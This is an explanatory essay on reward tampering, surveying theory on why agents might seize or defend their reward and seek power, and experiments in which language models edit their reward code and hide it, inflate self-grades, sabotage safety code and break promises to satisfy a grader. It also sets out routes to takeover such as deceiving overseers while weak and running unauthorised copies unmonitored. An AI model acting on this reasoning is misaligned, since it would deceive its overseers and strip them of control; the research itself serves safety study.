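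In a causal influence diagram, the motive appears as a path from today's decision to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's action, the state of the world and the reward as today's function measures it. The diagram for the agent that ignores changes has no such path. In the grid world with the wrong settings, the planning agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

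The planning agent protects its goals, like Omohundro's chess robot. It no longer has a motive to wirehead, but it will defend the reward function it started with, including any mistakes. Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update to the reward function as reward tampering, so by their definition this version of the remedy only replaces one kind of tampering with another. The 2016 paper acknowledges the same problem with its realistic agents, which will resist if the designers specify the initial goal wrongly and try to change it.

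However, an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can't prepare for later corrections, and it won't protect the function from accidents. Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage or about being unable to change the function. The designer may not choose deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally plan for such changes, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, naturally ignores them.

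One design has the agent try to learn what the user really wants. Such an agent treats the manager's corrections as evidence, so it has a reason to seek them out. In the grid world, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But it may interrogate the user by force to get more evidence, and it may ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes. Another design has the agent work out which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action. This gives it little reason to manipulate the user, though it may disregard a correction that the user would not have made in those imagined circumstances.

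### When the inputs are false

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function can leave that function unchanged and still feed it false information. The 2016 paper points out that its result doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera knows that the diamonds aren't there, so it gets no reward for them. This requires an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model will run into simpler problems first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

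The reply doesn't deal with every difficulty. Majha and colleagues suggest that an agent able to edit its own memory might change its beliefs to whichever ones earned the most reward. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this motive if it ignores future changes to its own model, but the reward function must still read the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering a state of mind that the function wrongly scores as success.

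In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assumed that the agent can influence all of its feedback. In their method, a supervisor gives approval for possible actions, and the action the supervisor is asked about is chosen separately from the action the agent takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't systematically earn itself a better rating. They proved that this removes the incentive to tamper for one natural class of corruption, and their algorithms also worked in complex three-dimensional simulations.

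### From ideal agents to trained ones

All these results concern an agent that plans, has a model of where its reward comes from, and can reach that source. Without planning, the agent won't give up points now for more points later. If it doesn't know that a scoring program exists, it can't plan to change it, though it might stumble on an action that does. If the scoring program is secure, tampering is too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, so they concentrated on the agent's motive.

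Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a clear design principle saves people from having to guess which agents are safe. But the principle fails if the reward function affects the world by some route other than the agent's actions. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. An agent that plans for changes might also alter the function because the user's reaction would tell it something useful. The paper mainly covers agents that learn while they work and leaves the details of training on previously collected data for later.

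Training may also fail to produce the plan that earns the most reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for finishing and for relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs directly, a form of input tampering. Using the reset could earn an agent at most 0.75 per attempt. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal.

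An ideal agent would therefore have tampered a little and finished the task. Only 2 of 80 trained agents learned to solve the task with the reset action available, against 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of 20 agents learned with the reset and all 20 did without it. The easy reward had kept the agents from learning. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they hadn't found a better plan. Subtracting 0.1 points for each use of the reset led agents to solve the task in every run.

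*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a different reward, in which the number of agents solving a task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Late in training, those agents used the reset on 7.9% of their steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. How often an agent tampers can therefore be a poor measure of how much harm the opportunity to tamper has done.

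These small agents did worse than an ideal reward-maximiser. A language model might depart from the theory in the opposite direction, leaving its grader alone because training never made it pursue reward. However, Africa and Ting found that models inflated their own grades when the grades determined their reward.

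## Would control of its own reward satisfy an agent, or lead it to seek power?

An agent that can set its own reward no longer needs to do its task, and researchers disagree about what it would do instead. Some expect it to do nothing, since it already has all the reward it can get. Others expect it to defend its reward against anyone who might take it away, and to seek as much power as that defence requires. What it does depends largely on how far ahead it plans.

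### A machine that stops working

In many stories about AI takeover, a program earns a point for every paperclip it makes, becomes extremely intelligent and turns the whole world into paperclips. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why such a program wouldn't raise its own score instead, which would be faster and more reliable than building factories. An agent that did so would "brick" itself, or make itself useless, because it would ignore commands and take no interest in anything else. Developers could make the score harder to change, but a more intelligent agent would get past those barriers.

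If this is right, wireheading is a safeguard, because an agent good enough at hacking to be dangerous would first hack its own reward and stop acting. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they don't expect this to hold for much more capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

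Whether control of its own reward would satisfy an agent depends on what the agent wants. If it wants the score file to show the highest possible number once, a single edit is enough. But an agent that maximises its total reward over time wants a high reward at every later step, and an administrator could restore the old file tomorrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". It also noted that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who provides its reward.

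An agent could still disable itself by accident if the tampering damaged its ability to plan. Otherwise, it can keep planning for events that might end its reward, as Ring and Orseau's agent did when it used the delusion box and protected its own code.

### Why ten paperclips may not be enough

Bostrom calls one way this could go wrong "infrastructure profusion". EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential.

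Even a goal with a clear end point might lead an agent to seek power. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, because it may have miscounted or its camera may be faulty. Checking again is always worth slightly more than doing nothing, so it keeps building better instruments and more computers. Similarly, a wireheading agent can always become a little more certain that its reward will stay high.

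The paperclip AI, like Omohundro's chess robot, could seek power without wanting to dominate anybody. This is a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being clever is not the same as wanting to dominate.

A harder objection to answer, raised by readers of the summary, is that people usually settle for a good enough result and a machine could do the same. An AI that accepts 99% certainty has no reason to count its paperclips again. One reader added that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" should also be able to understand an instruction to stop afterwards and leave the world as it was. Bostrom's example therefore applies to agents that maximise the probability of success, not to every agent with a modest goal.

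### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a reward-maximising agent can be expected to seize and defend its reward. Their argument has six assumptions, which Cohen later defended one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Their main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to improve the world.

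The first assumption is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. An agent could hardly outperform a human therapist, for example, without good ideas about the causes of a patient's depression. Cohen takes this to include hypotheses about where reward comes from. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the display and the camera's picture of it, so two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

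- **The box hypothesis** (μdist, for "distal"): the reward is the number the box displays.
- **The camera hypothesis** (μprox, for "proximal"): the reward is the number the camera sees.

The designers want the agent to act on the box hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues assume the agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis, so it considers both.

They also assume that the agent understands what it gains and loses by learning, and that it loses little by finding out which hypothesis is right. Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.

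Suppose the agent earns 0.7 points a step honestly, has a discount factor of 0.99 and thinks the camera hypothesis is 10% likely. It gives up at most 0.7 points by spending one step on a test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 point a step from then on, which is worth about 30 extra points after discounting. A 10% chance of that is worth about 3 points, so the test is worth running. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same chance is worth only about 0.3 points, so the agent doesn't run the test.

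The test supports the camera hypothesis because the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward. Every reward reaches the agent through the camera, so the test could not have had another result, and no observation can show that the camera's picture is irrelevant. After the test, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees, whatever the state of the world.

The agent also needs a way to take over its grader. Cohen and colleagues assume that if nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules something out, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably do it. An agent that can talk to people or use the internet has a very wide range. Finally, they assume that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won, including a contest with humans over computers and power stations.

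Once the agent has put a 1 in front of the camera, its reward can't go any higher, but the agent can still make that reward more secure. Asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference might damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make this less likely, and it has no other use for the energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that humans would have to compete with it for every usable joule on Earth. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) similarly suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure.

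Switching off the agent might not end the danger. Cohen points out that a plan that depended on the agent staying on would be needlessly fragile, so the agent might create a helper to carry it out. That helper could be a powerful system that keeps guarding the reward channel of the switched-off computer. The original agent would then be as inert as the harmless view predicts, but the helper would still be dangerous.

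### What the critics reject

The main dispute is whether a trained agent would pursue reward at all. Alex Turner's well-known essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent trained by reward may end up wanting something else, much as people learn from dopamine without trying to maximise it.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out from its early rewards what counts as success and pursue that. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately optimising reward. An agent that had learned this strategy in video games would have reason to try it elsewhere. Cohen accepts that an agent could become superhuman at chess just by trying to win at chess.

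Cohen argues that the comparison with people fails because humans have innate desires as well as learned ones. A critic commenting on Cohen's essay replied that Cohen had misread the opposing case, which does include reward circuits that people inherit genetically. The critic then imagined a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because he knows they would change what he cares about. An agent could likewise understand exactly how its reward works and choose not to tamper with it.

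Cohen answered that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter if it treats reward as the measure of success. But a player can use the score to learn a game without wanting points from cheating. That player and a pure reward-maximiser behave identically until they have a chance to cheat, so the video game example doesn't show which of them training would produce.

An AI could still be dangerous if Cohen's account of its motive is wrong. Quintin Pope, another critic of the idea that agents pursue reward, expects that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, so that people couldn't use the button to change its values. The AI would be protecting its goals, like Omohundro's chess robot.

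Cohen agrees that some of the other assumptions can fail:

- **No bias against the camera hypothesis.** An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may never consider the computer that counts its wins, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory. Cohen expects economically useful agents to know about the real world, where the physical source of reward is easier to imagine.
- **Rational learning.** The 2020 paper describes a pessimistic agent that gives a plan no more credit than its least favourable plausible hypothesis allows. Under the box hypothesis, covering the camera earns little, so this agent never runs the test.
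- **A cheap test.** An agent that looks only a short way ahead gives up a larger share of what it cares about when it stops to experiment. An agent that no longer sees any rewards can't run the test at all. Cohen expects it to hedge, protecting a 1 in front of the camera while also trying to raise the number on the box.
- **A possible takeover of the grader.** Sealing the agent and its human operator in a room, and ending the task if anything breaches the seal, might allow a proof that the agent can't interfere. Cohen doubts that many developers would go to the trouble.

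Another objection in the comments is that catastrophe doesn't follow from the six assumptions alone. They may imply that an agent would interfere with its reward, but the conclusion also requires the agent to keep making itself more secure long after it controls the grader. Cohen makes the argument only about an agent strong enough to survive attempts to destroy it, even with conventional weapons, and not about AI that is merely as capable as a human.

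Cohen's essay nevertheless puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. Cohen made deliberately optimistic guesses about the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each possible way, such as through effective laws, and these added up to 61%. Only 10 of those 61 percentage points came from the chance that every dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one of the six assumptions. Someone who doubts that trained agents pursue reward would put that chance much higher.

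### How far ahead the agent looks

Suppose an agent has taken over its grader and receives 1 point a step until it loses control. At each step there is a fixed chance q that somebody restores the old system, after which the agent gets nothing. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ, and the agent receives it only if it has kept control until then, which has a probability of (1 − q)ᵗ. Adding up all the steps gives

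value = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

The chance of losing control therefore acts like a second discount factor. The table shows the value for three agents at different levels of risk:

| Discount factor | 1% chance of loss per step | 0.1% | 0.01% | No chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

Cutting the risk from 1% to zero raises the value of the agent's position from 91 to 1,000 for the agent with a discount factor of 0.999, but by less than one point for the agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Both agents have wireheaded completely and receive the maximum reward at every step, but only the far-sighted one has much to gain from power.

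The far-sighted agent will also take much larger risks to become secure. If each agent faces a 1% risk per step of losing its reward for good, it might try to remove everyone who could interfere, which would either make it perfectly secure or end its reward permanently. The far-sighted agent gains on average if the attempt has more than a 9% chance of success, while the short-sighted agent needs about 92%. If success were certain but took time, the far-sighted agent would give up reward for almost 2,400 steps to achieve it, while the short-sighted agent wouldn't give up even one step of reward.

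The far-sighted agent becomes more cautious when people already leave it alone. At a 0.01% risk per step, it needs a 91% chance of success to justify an attempt, because it would lose nearly everything if it failed. Complete security would still add 91 points, as much as its whole position was worth at a 1% risk, so it has a reason to seek that security if it can do so without provoking anyone. Cohen's conclusion depends on such opportunities continuing to exist and on the agent being strong enough to take them.

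A far-sighted agent that isn't yet strong enough to take over has a reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give such an agent a strong motive to preserve itself and deceive people. The reward available after a takeover could be so large that the agent would pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion, in which case people could infer little about its plans from its good behaviour.

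### Motives that are cheap to satisfy

Developers train language models on tasks that end, so a model might learn to care only about its score on the current task. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen (2026) examined this possibility for the AI safety organisation. A fitness-seeker is an AI whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Reward-seeking is one such motive, but Mallen thinks training could produce others just as easily:

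| What the AI wants | What this means in the support office | Effect on the risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward | Full marks for this batch of tickets | Depends on how long the episode lasts |
| High return on the current action, the discounted sum of rewards that follow it | The most points from this one reply | Lower, because a single action can hardly seize power |
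| Influence in deployment, when the AI does real work | To be the version that the company keeps using | Higher, because it will hide behaviour that might get it replaced |

Language-model training often gives one reward at the end of an episode. A model that seeks reward on the episode then behaves the same in training as one that seeks return on each action, so developers can't tell the two motives apart from the scores.

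In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that fitness-seekers are generally safer than "schemers", which perform well in training only because it serves some long-term goal. Many fitness-seekers want something people could provide using almost no resources, such as a high number in a score file. They are also selfish, so one copy would readily report another's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so. And because the current task is their only chance to get what they want, they are more likely to cheat openly than to wait for years. Mallen sees signs of such motives in current models, although they are difficult to measure.

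The length of an episode has much the same effect as the discount factor. Suppose an agent gets one point per step while it controls its score, has a 1% chance of losing that control at each step, and cares only about the current episode. With 20 steps left, it can expect about 18.2 points, so perfect security would add less than 2. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode of 10,000 steps, it can expect about 100 points, and perfect security would raise that to 10,000. The longer episode gives the agent a strong motive to seek control, even though it still doesn't care what happens afterwards.

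### How a short-term motive could contribute to a takeover

An AI with no ambition can still do work that looks better than it is, which Mallen calls "Potemkin work". A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Safety research and strategy are much harder to check than research on making AI more capable, where developers can run the new system and see whether its scores improve. A company that relied on such an AI for both kinds of work might build more powerful systems while wrongly believing that it could control them. If the company then lost control, the fitness-seeker would have helped cause this without wanting it. Mallen considers sloppy work of this kind a substantial risk already.

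A fitness-seeker's motive is easy to satisfy, which also makes it easy to exploit. A person or another AI that wanted power could promise a fitness-seeker high reward in return for help. The promise would be credible if the takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winner could provide the reward using very few of its resources. Mallen also suggests, with less confidence, that a fitness-seeker might help without an explicit offer if it expected whoever ended up in power to reward its past behaviour.

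Fitness-seekers might also take power for themselves. Mallen has some doubts that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But if the AI became strong enough, it might secure its reward more reliably by force than by depending on unpredictable people, even people who intended to give it what it wanted.

Selfish copies would first have to cooperate. Mallen compares their problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only in return for payment in town, but a purely selfish traveller has no reason to pay once there. Copies that helped to seize the reward system would likewise have to trust the copies that ended up controlling it to reward them. But the copies in control would give up so little by rewarding their helpers that even a slight regard for them might be enough. Mallen is therefore not very reassured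 by the difficulty of cooperation.

### How short-term aims could become long-term

Fitness-seeking may also be unstable. An AI that seeks reward has a clear target during training, but once it is deployed there may be no reward to seek. If it notices this, it may start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. An extremely ambitious assignment or the need to cover up an earlier lie could also lead it to adopt a larger goal.

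Only one copy might need to develop a long-term goal. That copy would have a reason to recruit others through shared memory files, messages or code, whereas a copy that wants only its current reward has much less reason to spread that motive. As an example of a trait spreading between copies, Mallen cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread, but not that copies would adopt a plan to gain power. Mallen thinks all the ways AIs inside a company could directly cause a catastrophic loss of control are implausible for now, but considers this kind of spread the most plausible of them.

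Developers could make the problem worse by repeatedly training against the misconduct they notice. An AI that openly grabs reward is easy to catch, so this training may select for AIs that want influence and avoid doing anything that would get them replaced. Such an AI might initially care only about remaining in use for the current deployment. Once its place was secure, any slight concern for its influence in later years would affect its decisions more.

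A rogue deployment could have a similar effect. An AI might start unauthorised copies of itself just to explore its surroundings unmonitored. People would then find out unless somebody prevented it. The obvious next step would be for the AI to hide what it had done, and it would have computing power on which to plan this unobserved.

Training an AI continually on its real work would make its aims less likely to drift, because it would still have a clear reward to pursue. But if developers scored each action by its contribution to the whole deployment, the AI might come to treat months of work as a single episode. All its actions would then share a goal, and it would have a reason to protect its reward for much longer.

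## Do today's models pursue or tamper with their reward?

Arguments that an AI would seize control of its reward usually assume that the AI wants reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, argued that training would rarely produce an AI that does. Researchers have since looked for this motive in language models by leaving reward code within a model's reach, letting models grade themselves, and teaching models false facts about what their graders rate highly.

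### What reward does to an agent

Textbooks on reinforcement learning describe an agent that tries to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner treats reward only as something that strengthens whatever led to it, including the agent's thoughts. If a support agent is rewarded while working out why a customer's printer jammed, training strengthens its habit of working out why printers jam, even if the agent never thought about the reward.

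Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner sees no reason for the robot to grab the button once it understands that the button controls its training, because training has strengthened its habits of finding rubbish and picking it up. The robot also has the same reason as the "realistic" chess agent to leave its reward alone, since pressing its own button would gradually make it care about buttons instead of rubbish.

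Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that heads for red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for animals that passed on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that aim to pass on as many genes as possible.

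Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. To qualify, the support agent would have to prefer earning a point for an unsolved ticket to solving a ticket for no points. Ordinary cheating doesn't show whether a model meets this definition. A coding model that copies the expected answers into its program to pass the tests may be pursuing reward, or it may just have learned that passing the tests is the task.

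Turner acknowledges that the argument applies only to training methods that strengthen past behaviour, not to agents like AIXI that explicitly search for the plan with the most reward. It also fits language models less well than Turner first thought. The robot starts training with no idea of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen. A language model has already read about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. Some of its early reasoning may therefore be about the grader, and if that reasoning raises its score, training will strengthen it. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

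### From flattery to editing the reward code

Anthropic looked for reward tampering in 2024, when Claude 3 was its current model. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating. The earliest tasks rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views. In a later task, the model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished.

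In the last setting, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the part that set its reward. They never trained the model in this setting, so if it tampered there, it was extending what it had learned from milder cheating.

The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A second model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

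The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. The usual harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The experiment's setup encouraged tampering. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a supposedly private "scratchpad" for planning. To tamper, the model only had to change an open file. It is also unclear why the model tampered, because a model that has learned to falsify checklists might falsify a reward function out of the same habit. Turner counts the result as support for the 2022 objection, since the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials.

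Learning to cheat can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When they used it as a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work, including the code for their own study.

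Sabotaging a safety project earns a model no reward, so a desire for reward can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned something broader, such as that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules. A remedy called "inoculation prompting" fits this reading. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it isn't defying them when it cheats. The researchers found that a model trained this way still cheated but no longer misbehaved more widely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the remedy partial and cites later work in which models still generalised badly.

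### When a model grades its own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own answers, and sometimes use those judgements in training. Africa and Ting studied what happens if a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward.

They first proved a version of the earlier result that an optimal agent tampers if this guarantees more reward than honest work. Their version shows how much each honest step costs the agent. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering always earns exactly 1, and that the agent can tamper at any time. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that always tampers then collects the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step, and does as well as possible from then on, collects at most

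r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first amount minus the second is 1 − r. If honest work earns at most 0.7, the agent gives up at least 0.3 points with each honest step.

The answer no longer depends on the discount factor γ, because tampering that works at once is better even for a short-sighted agent, whereas a break-in that takes five steps tempts only a far-sighted one. The proof assumes that tampering is free and certain to succeed, so its conclusion almost restates its assumptions. Those assumptions do describe self-grading, where the model can tamper just by writing down a perfect grade.

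Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions got the same instructions for grading themselves, so any difference in how they graded had to arise because the grade counted only in Selfgrade.

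The models' tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much the summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its real score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries in the Honest condition, where they had nothing to gain from it, and their grades exceeded their real scores by about 0.55. The gap was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, so giving them control of the reward added about 0.37. Part of the 0.55 gap may come from ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the reference summary.

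The models exaggerated less on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest condition. Africa and Ting suggest that earning reward honestly is less certain on an ambiguous task, so a model starts to favor a guaranteed perfect grade earlier in training.

Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its own grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But in the Selfgrade condition, a right answer earned no reward unless the model also gave itself a higher grade, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had.

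The experiment is good evidence that training strengthens tampering when tampering raises reward, but weaker evidence that the models pursued reward as a goal. High grades led to high rewards, so the training algorithm made high grades more common, as it would have done with any other behaviour that raised reward. A model could learn to get high grades without understanding that its grade and its reward were the same number.

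### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Scores alone often don't show whether a model seeks its grader's approval or wants to help its developers. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished these motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI responding to it. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the instructions because a capable model may recognise a test. When they described a conflict between graders and users to GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, it called the conflict a test and wrote the code that users supposedly liked.

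Most of the claims were about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text in Python, which makes no difference to how the program runs. If a model learns that its grader prefers double quotes and starts to use them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users prefer them too. Early trials ran into this problem. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned of a fictional EU law about coding style and concluded that the leadership must support it.

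To rule this out, the researchers set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure was

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always sides with the grader, and −100 for one that always sides with users. The researchers made the same comparison for every pair among four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

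The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, it correctly identified which party each model served. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when they set the grader against users. The method did less well with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the method, because the model had started out favouring the grader.

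They then used four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The versions were saved at different points in a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three parties changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents, which should have widened every gap.

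The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have remembered the invented facts less often during the longer exercises.

### Keeping a promise only when honesty pays

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty as the behavior being tested. Their new documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool. It could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

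| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In one example, the late version recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail unfinished work, made the promise, and broke it without telling the user. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to regulators or face negative consequences, showed a similar pattern.

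The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model mostly honest, even though it read in the same documents that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer could take some comfort from this, since a grader that really rewards honesty gets honest behaviour from the model, but the honesty may last only as long as the model believes such a grader is evaluating it.

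The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks without supervising how they reached their answers. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests, which is a simple form of reward tampering. The model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. The model based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an average gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents didn't mention test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than editing them.

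This is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of Turner's objection. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour to suit a new belief about its grader, so it wasn't only repeating behaviour that training had strengthened. But it doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The model broke its promise to finish the task, so it never had to choose between finishing the task and getting reward.

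The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that not finding reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect it had on o3.

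### Signs of the same motive in newer models

A simpler way to look for reward-seeking is to read models' written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text beside the request described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

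A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is seeking reward. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have acted on a belief about the grader without writing it down. A model can also mention reward without mainly pursuing it, as a student might talk about marks while mainly wanting to understand the subject.

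According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes whose tasks never mentioned grading. It also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were hard, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping it score well. This result doesn't show whether the model used the representation to cheat or just to work out what a vague task required.

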